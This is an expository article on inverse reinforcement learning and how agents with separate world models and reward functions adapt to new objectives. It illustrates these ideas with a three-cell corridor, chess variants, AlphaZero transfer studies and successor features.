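# Inverse reinforcement learning and changing reward functions: how agents with a world model take on new objectives

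## Rewards, world models and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer supplies a numerical reward and an algorithm searches, mostly by trial and error, for behaviour that maximises it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm as a mapping from a reward function to behaviour. IRL inverts that mapping by inferring a reward function from behaviour.

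Both directions, from reward to behavior and from behavior to reward, matter to anyone building an agent whose objective may change. A chess player who is told that a different outcome now counts as a win does not have to relearn how the bishop moves. She can work out new play from what she already knows about the game. A machine can do the same if it keeps its knowledge of how the world works separate from its reward function, and if someone supplies the new objective. Often a person can state that objective directly, but when stating it is hard and demonstrating it is feasible, IRL can be used instead.

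### The Markov decision process

Work in both directions mostly uses one piece of mathematics, the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, which gives a number to each step;
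- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for $\gamma$ times as much for every step the agent has to wait for it.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. Definitions of the reward vary slightly. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list versions that assign the reward to a state, to a state and action together, or to a whole transition.

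A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its value function gives the discounted reward that the agent can expect from a state if it follows that policy from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right]$$

The agent's job is to find a policy that makes this as large as possible. The best achievable value, $V^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

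$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s')\right]$$

The value of a state is the reward for the best next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. Although $V^*$ appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution when the states and actions are finite in number and $\gamma$ is below 1, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. We can find the solution by starting from any guess, putting it into the right-hand side, taking the result as the next guess, and repeating. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so this is slow when $\gamma$ is close to 1. An optimal action in any state is one that achieves the maximum. The quantity inside the brackets, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the value of taking action $a$ now and behaving optimally afterwards.

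People easily confuse reward with value, and the difference matters a great deal when objectives change. Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, illustrates it with chess. The reward is 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for every other. A player protects her queen only because it helps her win, so having a queen has value but earns no reward. The notes also describe an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which researchers asked people to choose between short clips of play and fitted a reward to their choices. People tend to favour clips that lead towards a good outcome, but the researchers fitted the reward as if people judged only what happened within each clip. Reaching the key in the game requires climbing a ladder, and the agent trained on the fitted reward climbed to the top rung and stalled there.

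### A corridor with two exits

A small example illustrates these parts. Three cells, numbered 1, 2 and 3, lie in a row, with exit L to the left of cell 1 and exit R to the right of cell 3. In each cell the agent can move left or right, and the move always succeeds. Moving left from cell 1 or right from cell 3 takes the agent through the exit and ends the episode. The agent receives its reward on that move, and every other move earns zero. The discount factor is 0.9.

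| | Pay at exit L | Pay at exit R |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 4 | 2 |
| Task B | 1 | 2 |

The two tasks have the same cells, moves and discount, and differ only in the reward at L. So an agent that has learned task A and now faces task B is, in one sense, missing very little information. How it can use the new reward value depends on what else it has stored.

### World model and reward

A world model is an agent's knowledge of what follows from each action in each state. In the corridor it consists of six facts, one for each cell and direction, such as "left from cell 2 leads to cell 1". None of them includes the rewards at the exits. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) show a dynamics model and a reward function as separate boxes that both feed into a reinforcement learning procedure, which outputs a policy. Designers sometimes train a single model to predict both rewards and next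 states. Such a model has the old objective built into it, which is a good reason to reserve the term "world model" for the transitions alone.

The separation has a limit, because a reward function can only refer to what the agent's states represent. Van Roy points out that a person may have different states in mind from those the agent constructs from its observations, and may attach her rewards to her own. If she cares whether the corridor floor is wet, but the agent's states record only the cell number, no assignment of numbers to cells and moves can express what she wants. The agent would need a richer world model before it could represent the new reward.

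### Model-based and model-free agents

Rawat and Rust call a reinforcement learning method model-free if it does not require explicit knowledge of the transition probabilities, and model-based otherwise. The procedure above for solving the Bellman equation is model-based, because $P$ appears in it. The standard model-free example is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, acts, sees the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and adjusts one entry:

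$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one that uses what just happened. The environment itself produces $s'$, so the agent never needs $P$. The price is experience: the proof that the table converges to $Q^*$ requires the agent to go on trying every action in every state indefinitely, with a step size that shrinks at a suitable rate.

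A Q-learner trained on task A in the corridor learns six values, one for each combination of cell and direction. These are enough to act well, but each value mixes the corridor's layout with the rewards at the exits, and the two can't be separated from the table alone. A model-based agent stores the six facts about movement separately from the two rewards, so it can replace one reward and solve the problem again.

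Model-based and model-free agents may behave identically until something changes. An online essay, *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, borrows an example from noughts and crosses. One player searches through the rules for the best move and another looks its move up in a table, yet both play the same way. The essay likens them to model-based and model-free learning, provided the table was learned from experience and not written by a programmer. If the rules changed so that three in a row lost, the searching player could adjust on its next move, while the other would still have a table of moves for the old game.

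The line is blurry, though. One commenter on the essay argues that AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and similar games, looks fairly goal-directed even without its tree search, and prefers to speak of a spectrum. Rawat and Rust class AlphaZero as model-based because its search uses the rules of the game to plan. They also observe that most recent successes of reinforcement learning use a model to simulate experience during training, even where the learning algorithm itself is model-free. So whether a system counts as model-based can depend on whether one looks at how it trains or how it acts. If an agent's objective changes after training, the relevant question is whether it still has a usable model at that point.

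### The inverse problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the inverse problem in 1998. *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a literature review, describes the task as determining a reward function from an agent's behaviour over time and a model of its environment. Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which describes it as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". Arora and Doshi's survey formally defines the problem as finding the reward function that best explains a demonstrator's policy or a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), given an MDP without its reward function.

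In the corridor, an observer who knows the layout watches somebody walk out through L and tries to infer the reward at each exit. This inference depends on the observer knowing the transitions and the demonstrator acting optimally. Even if both assumptions hold, the observer cannot recover the values 4 and 2 from one walk, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and IRL algorithms differ largely in how they choose among the rewards that fit.

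Control theorists and economists worked on similar problems before inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust trace inverse optimal control, the control theory version, to work by Rudolf Kalman in 1964. By the 1980s, economists were estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices, using nearly the same mathematics as inverse reinforcement learning.

Ng and Russell had two uses in mind. One was scientific, to find the reward that a natural system is optimising, such as the foraging bees and songbirds mentioned in the McGill slides. The other was apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert. They favoured inferring the expert's reward function over the simpler approach of copying the expert's policy, because they considered the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in Jordan Alexander's introduction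 *Learning from humans*, The Gradient, 2018).

A reward can be more succinct than a policy, because a policy has to cover every state while a reward may need only a few numbers. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known project in which IRL recovered an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, and reinforcement learning then used the result to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Succinctness is relative, however. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a model of route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, has 360 million parameters. It is safer to make the weaker claim found elsewhere in Ng and Russell's paper, that the reward is "often" the more parsimonious description.

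Transferability is the stronger reason, and the one that matters when circumstances change. Arora and Doshi report Russell's argument that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless, with no straightforward way to patch it. On this argument, the reward still applies after the change and at worst needs extending to new states. Rawat and Rust cite a case from Fu and colleagues (2018), who trained simulated four-legged robots from demonstrations and then disabled two of the legs. The robot trained only to match the demonstrator's behaviour failed completely, while the one given a reward that the researchers had inferred in a form meant to transfer developed a new crawling gait.

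Economists estimate preferences for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, at rates that have varied little, so a statistical summary of what Danes buy is almost no help in predicting what they would buy under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022; also described by Rawat and Rust) estimated the preferences behind the purchases and used them to compute what would happen under tax rates Denmark had never tried.

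All of this applies to the demonstrator's actual reward. A reward that only fits the observed behaviour can give wrong predictions once the transitions change, so the advantage of inferring a reward over copying the behaviour depends on how far the behaviour narrows down the possible rewards. Watching people is also often a slower way to learn what they want than being told. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of someone who wants coffee at eight every morning, and who would find it much easier to tell a machine this than to make the coffee herself for several days while it watches.

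### Three senses of a changing reward

"The reward changed" can describe different events. Suppose an observer watches a woman in the corridor. On Monday she starts in cell 1 and leaves through L, so the observer concludes that L has the higher reward. On Tuesday she starts in cell 3 and leaves through R, which the observer now has to explain.

Perhaps she has a new task because someone told her that R carries a higher reward today, and she is responding sensibly. Or perhaps her preferences have changed, and what lies behind L appeals to her less than it did on Monday. Nothing about her may have changed at all. If both exits give her the same reward, she would take the nearer one each day, and only the observer's mistaken estimate of her reward needs revising.

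The two walks alone are not enough to determine which of these is right, but an agent that has to act should treat its old evidence differently in each case. If the task is new, Monday's walk is still good evidence about Monday's task, and the agent can keep its world model and compute new behaviour. If her preferences have changed, Monday's walk is evidence about a reward she no longer has, and the agent also has to consider whether it helped cause the change. If the estimate was wrong, both walks are evidence about the same reward, and the agent should use them together. Ramachandran and Amir formalise this last kind of revision in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the observer holds a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it on the expert's actions.

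A reward function can change while an agent is still learning part of it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies a person whose reward in each task is a sum, $Y=\theta_\star+R$. The agent knows $R$, which is specific to the task (successful parallel parking, for example). It has to infer $\theta_\star$, which stays the same across tasks and which the person cannot communicate directly. From one task to the next, $R$ changes and the agent's estimate of $\theta_\star$ improves. An agent that did not separate the two parts might attribute a lasting dislike to parking, and then have to learn it again in the next task.

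## Sorting out what a new objective changes: from chess to its variants

Before an agent can respond to a new task, someone has to work out whether the task changes the reward function, the transitions between states, or both. Chess variants, which come in three kinds, are good practice for this because each one changes a known part of a familiar game.

- Only the reward changes. All the pieces move as before, but finished games score differently. Stalemate, in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, might count as a win for the player who forced it instead of a draw. More drastically, the checkmated player might win.
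- Only the rules of movement change. In no-castling chess, players lose the special move that brings the king to safety beside a rook. Checkmate still wins.
- Both change. In losing chess, or antichess, a player who can capture must do so, the king is an ordinary piece, and whoever loses all her pieces first wins.

### The parts of an AlphaZero-style player

What an agent can keep when its objective changes depends on how it is built. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, whose parts are fairly easy to separate.

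A rules simulator lists the legal moves in a position and works out where each one leads. This is the world model, and programmers supply it. A scoring rule gives each final position −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win, and this is the reward function. A value network takes any position and outputs a number $v$, an estimate of the eventual score. A move-suggesting network outputs a vector $\mathbf{p}$ with a probability for each move. (In AlphaZero these are two outputs of a single neural network.)

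The fifth part, Monte Carlo tree search, combines the others. It simulates many continuations from the current position. Each simulation follows moves that the search has rarely tried, that have a high probability in $\mathbf{p}$, and that have led to good values in earlier simulations. When a simulation reaches a new position, the search takes the value network's estimate there, or the true score if the game is over, and averages it into the value of every position along the path. After the simulations, it picks a move according to how often they chose each one.

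AlphaZero trains by playing against itself. After each game, with final score $z$, it adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term pulls $v$ towards the actual result, $z$. The second pulls $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the probabilities that the search assigned to the moves, and the third keeps the parameters small. The scoring rule affects the first term directly, through $z$, and the second indirectly, because the search that produced $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ relied on $v$. Both networks therefore depend on the old objective, and neither contains a single number that a programmer could change to update that objective.

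| Part | Only the scoring changes | No castling | Losing chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules simulator | Keep | Edit | Edit |
| Scoring of final positions | Edit | Keep | Edit |
| Search procedure | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Value network | Stale wherever the rescored result matters | Stale while either side could have castled | Stale almost everywhere |
| Move-suggesting network | Stale in the same positions | Stale in the same positions, and castling needs removing | Stale almost everywhere, and many suggestions are illegal |

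The agent keeps the search procedure but should discard any values and visit counts from an earlier search, because they were computed for the old game.

Once neither side has the right to castle, ordinary chess and no-castling chess are the same game from then on, so each position has the same value under best play. A value network trained on ordinary chess would therefore be as accurate as before in endgames, but its estimates in openings would be doubtful.

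Scoring stalemate as a win changes the correct value of the stalemate itself and of every earlier position from which a player could force it, even though the pieces move as before. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) shows an endgame in which a king and two knights have trapped a lone king without giving check. This position is a draw in ordinary chess and a win under the new scoring.

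If the checkmated player wins, it is tempting to keep the value network and reverse its sign. This gives the right answer to the wrong question. For any fixed policy $\pi$, reversing the reward does reverse the value, so $V^{\pi}_{-R}=-V^{\pi}_{R}$. But the agent should no longer follow the old policy, and the best value under the reversed reward is

$$\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{-R}=-\min_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{R}$$

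while reversing the sign of the old optimal value gives $-\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{R}$. Suppose the exits in task A of the corridor paid −4 and −2 instead of 4 and 2. Reversing the old value of cell 1 gives −4, but an agent there could walk back and forth for ever and earn 0. Chess has the further complication of an opponent. A player who wants to suffer checkmate has to leave her opponent no other choice, and she probably needs strong pieces to do it. So the old network's preference for having more pieces may still be roughly right, and a reversed network would have her throw them away.

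In losing chess that preference really is backwards. The value of the starting position also seems to be different. Chess players generally believe ordinary chess is a draw with best play, but Mark Watkins proved in 2016 that White can force a win in losing chess by opening with a pawn to e3. Later computations described in a Lichess blog post, *Antichess*, show that White can do it in fewer than 80 moves.

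Chess software reflects this division. *Variants*, from the python-chess programming library, has separate functions for checking whether a variant's special conditions have ended the game and who has won. It also lists separate endgame tables for each of several variants, which store results for positions with few pieces. Suicide chess and giveaway chess, two forms of losing chess, have the same moves but score stalemate differently, and each has its own tables.

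### Playable at once, but not well

An AlphaZero-style player can begin the new game as soon as someone edits its simulator and scoring rule. It will make only legal moves and will recognise a win when it reaches one. But it may not play well, because its search rarely reaches the end of the game and otherwise relies on the value network trained on the old game.

The corridor shows how badly an agent can do when it uses old values with new rewards. In task A, exit L gives a reward of 4 and exit R gives 2, and the optimal values of cells 1, 2 and 3 are 4, 3.6 and 3.24. In task B, L gives only 1. The agent knows the new rewards, but it looks one move ahead and uses the old value of the cell it would reach.

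| Cell | Move left | Move right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (exit L) | 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 | Right |
| 2 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92 | Left |
| 3 | 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 | 2 (exit R) | Left |

The agent moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 and never leaves. Its search uses the new reward of 1 for L, so it doesn't take that exit, but the old values still favor the cells near L. A deeper search fixes the problem because discounting shrinks the old values. Even from cell 3, right next to the better exit, R, the agent has to search seven moves ahead before leaving through R comes out best.

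Searching seven moves ahead is easy in a corridor but hard in chess. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 810,000 sequences of two moves by each side. AlphaZero searched some 80,000 positions a second and would need around ten seconds to examine them all. In practice it searches deeper only because its networks direct it to a few promising moves. After a change of objective, they direct it to moves that were promising in the old game.

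Researchers have tested this with real networks, though in a different game. In Hex, two players place stones and try to connect opposite sides of a board. In Misère Hex, they place stones the same way but the player who connects loses, so only the reward differs. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, trained AlphaZero-like players on many games and variants, including these two. They then moved each network to a related game without further training and had it play 300 games against a network trained on that game.

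After a change of board shape or winning condition, the transferred networks won significantly more than 0% of games in only a few cases. Transfer worked much better between boards of different sizes. Networks moved from a small board to a larger one often beat those trained on the larger board, and a network trained on minishogi, a small version of Japanese chess, won 97% of its games at full-size shogi. The losses show that the right rules and a search were not enough to beat a network trained on the new game, though they don't show that the transferred networks played at random.

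The researchers also gave the transferred networks another 20 hours of training in the new game, the same amount the specialists had received. Many ended up about as strong as the specialists or stronger. In a few cases, including some with a different winning condition, the transferred network still lost nearly every game, so old parameters can apparently be a worse starting point than random ones.

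### When the opponent's goal changes too

In chess, an agent's world model also has to cover the opponent's replies. Write $T(s,a)$ for the position after move $a$ in position $s$, which the rules determine. If the opponent follows a policy $\mu$, the chance that a player next faces position $s'$ is

$$P_{\mu}(s'|s,a)=\sum_{b:\,T(T(s,a),b)=s'}\mu\big(b\,|\,T(s,a)\big)$$

where the sum runs over the replies $b$ that lead to $s'$. A new scoring rule leaves $T$ alone, but it gives the opponent a new goal too, so $\mu$ changes and $P_{\mu}$ changes with it. It can therefore be true of the rulebook that only the reward has changed, and false of the agent's world model.

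Suppose the checkmated player now wins, and an agent has learned a model of its opponent from records of ordinary games. In those records, opponents who could give checkmate in one move did so. The agent would therefore expect to win at once by exposing its own king. But a real opponent who also knows the new rule will avoid giving checkmate if it has another legal move.

AlphaZero avoids the worst of this problem because it has no separate model of the opponent. It selects moves for both sides with the same search, so new scores for final positions apply to both players. The network that suggests moves still gives higher probability to replies that suited the old goal, and the search may need many simulations to overcome that. An agent playing against a person must also find out whether she knows about the new rule, because if she doesn't, its old model of her is still correct.

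### AlphaZero on nine variants

The best-known study of AlphaZero on altered chess is by Tomašev and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They tried nine variants. One counts stalemate as a win, and the other eight mainly change the moves: two restrict castling, five alter how pawns move, and one lets players capture their own pieces.

The team trained AlphaZero from scratch for every variant. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later journal article on the same work, specifies that each network started from random parameters and trained for a million steps. The researchers reused the search procedure, the network's architecture and the training settings, but they did not test how a network trained on ordinary chess would play any of the variants. The study therefore shows that the same learning method works under many sets of rules, but not how well an existing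 agent adapts when the rules change.

When AlphaZero played chess with stalemate counted as a win, stalemates decided 37.2% of the games that had a winner at one second per move, and 31% at one minute. Both figures overstate how much the rule changed play, because AlphaZero often gave stalemate where checkmate would have done equally well. The overall results barely changed. The journal article reports 2.4% fewer draws than in ordinary chess at one second per move and 0.8% fewer at one minute. The estimated values of the pieces hardly changed either. A network trained on ordinary chess would probably have played this variant decently, although nobody in the study tested this.

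Removing castling also left the piece values much the same, but it changed the openings. In ordinary chess, AlphaZero strongly prefers the Berlin Defence when White opens by advancing the king's pawn two squares. White's main reply in that line is to castle, so the line disappears without castling.

Letting pawns move sideways caused a larger shift, even though the goal of the game stayed the same. Pawns became so useful that AlphaZero often gave up a knight or bishop for two of them, which is normally a bad trade. A designer can list which parts have changed to see what is no longer reliable, but the list doesn't show how wrong the old values have become. A new reward can leave most of them nearly right, while a new way of moving one piece can change them a lot.

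### EngineLab and reversed objectives

*EngineLab*, a benchmark that Gu and Yuan presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, looks more directly at what carries over between variants. Its repository lists seven rule sets, including standard chess. The agents judge positions with handwritten features, such as the difference in material, the number of available moves and the safety of the king. The search takes legal moves and their results from the current rule set, so it adapts automatically, and the experiment can focus on which features still help.

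Gu and Yuan gave agents different combinations of features and played them against one another in tournaments. They measured each feature's importance with the Banzhaf power index, a tool from the study of voting. Roughly, the index averages how much adding the feature changes an agent's results, across all the combinations it could join. The score is positive if the feature tends to help the agent and negative if it tends to hurt.

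Six of the 11 features changed sign across the variants, and the top-ranked feature differed in five of the seven. Antichess shows how this can happen. The repository includes both a material feature, which rewards having more material than the opponent, and a "negative material" feature, which rewards having less.

The researchers also tested warm starts, in which a learner begins a new variant with what it learned in another. They ran all 42 ordered pairs of variants five times each. Warm starts helped between variants with a similar structure but reliably hurt learning when the earlier variant had an inverted objective. This agrees with the negative results in Soemers and colleagues' experiments. It also gives designers a fairly practical rule, which is that they can reuse old values as a starting point if the new goal resembles the old one, but may want to discard them if the new goal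 reverses the old one.

EngineLab is a small system, though. The repository describes a deliberately simple search, and it measures an agent's strength only against other agents in the same tournament. Hand-written features are also cruder than anything in AlphaZero's networks. A large network might have learned facts about the board that still hold when the objective is reversed, such as which squares a bishop attacks. It could perhaps reuse those facts while relearning which positions are good.

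### A chess player with no search

Some programs have no simulator or search to edit. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It learned from over 500 million positions, each paired with the move that the chess engine Stockfish rated best. The model takes a description of the board and outputs a move, and nothing in the program forces that move to be legal.

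The model's moves were all legal in the kinds of position it had trained on. The researchers had removed from the training data every position where a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three white queens. In those positions, the model still made legal moves 97.2% of the time. They also had it play two variants. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back rows but keeps the goal of checkmate. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black has to capture everything instead.

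| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Place in a tournament of six | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Rating on Lichess | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Share of Lichess players below it | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |

The other five players in each tournament were weakened versions of Stockfish. For Horde, the researchers had to use Fairy-Stockfish, which supports variants, because ordinary Stockfish searches for checkmate and Black has no king to attack. So search doesn't help with a new objective either, unless someone can change its goal.

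The model's knowledge of how pieces move carried over to Horde much better than its skill did. Mészáros and colleagues still see some adaptation in its games as Black, where they report 76 wins out of 250. That figure looks like a mistake, because their results table, which records no draws, implies 45 wins as Black and 31 as White, for a total of 76 across all 500 games.

A simpler explanation for the wins is that the model was playing ordinary chess on a strange board, since capturing undefended pawns is good in both games. Its input describes the board but not the goal, and its training had finished before it played any Horde. We also can't attribute the poor results entirely to the new objective, because Horde's positions are unfamiliar too, and unfamiliar positions alone can ruin the model's play. On invented boards with up to 15 white knights, where the goal was still checkmate, it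 matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time.

### Language models and altered rules

Unlike the chess transformer, a language model can be told the new rules. Gu and Yuan gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a description of each variant and asked it to predict how the features would rank. Its rankings had a correlation of +0.08 with the measured ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give. Its errors followed the priorities of standard chess.

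Later models also have trouble. In 2026, Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*. In atomic chess, a capture sets off an explosion that also removes neighbouring pieces, and a player can win by blowing up the enemy king, so both the transitions and the ways of winning change. The researchers chose 200 positions in which the habits of ordinary chess conflict with the atomic rules, asked for moves in each position under both sets of rules, and measured how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning. The average reduction was 2.1 to 4.6 times larger under the atomic rules.

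The test positions were selected because old habits mislead in them, so these figures are close to the worst case, and an average atomic position would presumably cause less trouble. The models' written reasoning is more informative, because it shows that knowing the new rule and using it to choose an action were separate abilities. In the most common failure to combine the rules correctly, a model applied the explosion rule properly at one step, which gave it grounds to reject a move, but this did not affect its choice.

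In all these tests the model has a description of the new rules. The task is harder without one. In one task in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), models had to infer how eight invented types of chess piece move. In *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021) built an agent for games such as Monopoly, where players often add house rules. The agent stores the rules as if-then statements and compares their predictions with what happens. When a prediction fails, it revises the rules and retrains in games simulated with the revised rules.

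Peng and colleagues define the altered game as one with new states, transitions, actions or observations but the same reward function. An agent that only checks its predictions of the next position could discover that castling is no longer allowed, but not that stalemate now counts as a win, because every move still leads to the same position as before. Someone has to tell it about the new scoring, or it has to reach a stalemate and observe the result.

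## Computing behaviour for a new reward from a known world model

When the corridor's task changes from A to B, the reward at exit L falls from 4 to 1. The best policy switches from going left in every cell to going right in every cell. The value of cell 1 falls from 4 to 1.62, cell 2 from 3.6 to 1.8, and cell 3 from 3.24 to 2.

A model-free agent cannot switch quickly from one policy to the other. If it leaves through L once and receives 1 instead of 4, it corrects its stored value for going left from cell 1, but the other five values in its table still date from task A. It therefore shuttles between cells 1 and 2, as the agent with the shallow search did. If it keeps learning, each real move corrects one more entry, and the inflated values eventually fall far enough that it leaves through R. But real moves can be slow, expensive or dangerous, and an agent with a world model can make the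 same corrections without moving.

### Planning afresh

The most direct method is to solve the Bellman equation again with the new reward, using the procedure of repeated guesses described earlier, which is called value iteration. The first guess can be zero everywhere, or it can be the old values. Under task B, the two starting points give these values for cells 1, 2 and 3:

| Passes | Starting from zero | Starting from task A's values |
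|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 3.6, 3.24 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 2 | 3.24, 3.6, 3.24 |
| 2 | 1, 1.8, 2 | 3.24, 2.92, 3.24 |
| 3 | 1.62, 1.8, 2 | 2.62, 2.92, 2.62 |
| 6 | no change | 2.13, 1.91, 2.13 |
| 9 | no change | 1.62, 1.8, 2 |

Both columns reach the same final values, but starting from the old values takes three times as long as starting from zero. From zero, the reward at R spreads one cell further with each pass. With the old values, neighbouring cells stay too high for many passes because each takes its value from the other, less 10%, until both fall below the value available from R.

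Each pass considers every state, every action, and every possible next state, so it takes up to $|S|^2|A|$ multiplications. This is trivial in the corridor. A full pass is infeasible in chess, or for a robot whose joints can take any angle, so the agent has to approximate the values or plan only for its current state.

Tree search is an example of the second option. An agent in cell 1 that knows the new rewards, and counts unfinished paths as zero, has to look three moves ahead to find R, which is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. If it looks only two moves ahead, it finds just the reward of 1 at L and takes it. With $b$ actions in each state, a search to depth $d$ covers up to $b^d$ action sequences. The agent needs no preparation for the new reward, but it has to search again after every move.

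*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) reports how long planning took for a simulated humanoid. The planner, MPPI, simulates many random variations on a sequence of actions and favours the ones that score well. With the true simulator as its world model, it took at least 30 minutes to produce 300 steps, or ten seconds, of movement. With a learned model, it did so poorly on every kind of task that the paper leaves it out of the main comparison.

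### Replaying imagined steps

Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed around 1990, combines a table of values with a model that the agent uses for practice. Unlike the world models discussed so far, Dyna's model includes the rewards. After each real move, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It adjusts the value of the move it has just made, using the Q-learning rule.
2. It records where the move led and what reward came with it.
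3. It picks a state and an action that it has tried before and looks up the recorded outcome.
4. It applies the Q-learning rule to this imagined move as if it had just happened, then returns to step 3 as often as time allows.

When task B begins, the agent (or its programmer) changes the recorded reward at L from 4 to 1. Suppose the step size is 1 and the agent replays the six possible moves in order from cell 1 to cell 3, left before right in each cell. After four rounds, or 24 imagined moves, going right has the higher value in every cell, and after a fifth round all six values are exact. The agent needs only one round if it first sets the table to zero, then replays the three moves to the right, starting next to R, and then the three moves to the left, starting next to L.

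The agent can do this in idle moments and then only has to look up a value when it acts, which makes Dyna attractive where decisions must be fast but there is time to compute between them. However, replay can only propagate rewards the agent has recorded. If the recorded reward for L is still 4, replay will lead the agent back to task A's policy.

### Successor features

Value iteration and Dyna both have to recompute values when the reward changes. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of this work by storing values in a form that keeps the reward separate. They assume that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of features, $r=\phi\cdot w$, where the features $\phi$ describe what happened in the step and the weights $w$ give how much each feature is worth. In the corridor, we can use two features, one that equals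 1 when the agent leaves through L and one that equals 1 when it leaves through R. Task A then has weights $w=(4,2)$ and task B has $w=(1,2)$.

The successor features of an action are the discounted sums of future features if the agent takes that action and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi_{t}\,\Big|\,s_0=s,a_0=a\right]$$

Since the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value is the same weighted sum of the successor features:

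$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w$$

So the agent can find the value of an old policy under any new weights with one multiplication per feature. It can learn $\psi$ from experience much as it learns ordinary values, because $\psi$ satisfies a Bellman equation with the features in place of the reward. If the agent doesn't know the new $w$, it can estimate the weights by fitting them to the rewards it receives.

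Here are the successor features in the corridor for two policies, always going left and always going right, with the values they give in task B.

| Cell and move | $\psi$, then always left | Value in B | $\psi$, then always right | Value in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, right | (0.81, 0) | 0.81 | (0, 0.81) | 1.62 |
| 2, left | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | (0, 0.73) | 1.46 |
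| 2, right | (0.73, 0) | 0.73 | (0, 0.9) | 1.8 |
| 3, left | (0.81, 0) | 0.81 | (0, 0.81) | 1.62 |
| 3, right | (0, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) | 2 |

An agent that has learned only task A has the successor features for "always left". In task B, these send it right from cell 3, which is correct, but still left from cells 1 and 2, which is wrong. Every number in that half of the table is accurate, but only for the old policy, under which an agent that steps right from cell 2 turns back at cell 3.

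Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, construct a similar counterexample and conclude that old successor features can only give an agent a head start when learning a new policy. That head start can be large. In a ten-by-ten grid whose goal moved between the corners, their successor-feature agent averaged 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for an agent that learned values directly.

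Barreto and colleagues' answer is to keep a library of policies. In each state, the agent works out what every stored policy would earn after each action, and takes the action with the highest figure that any of them gives:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_{a}\max_{i}\,\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w$$

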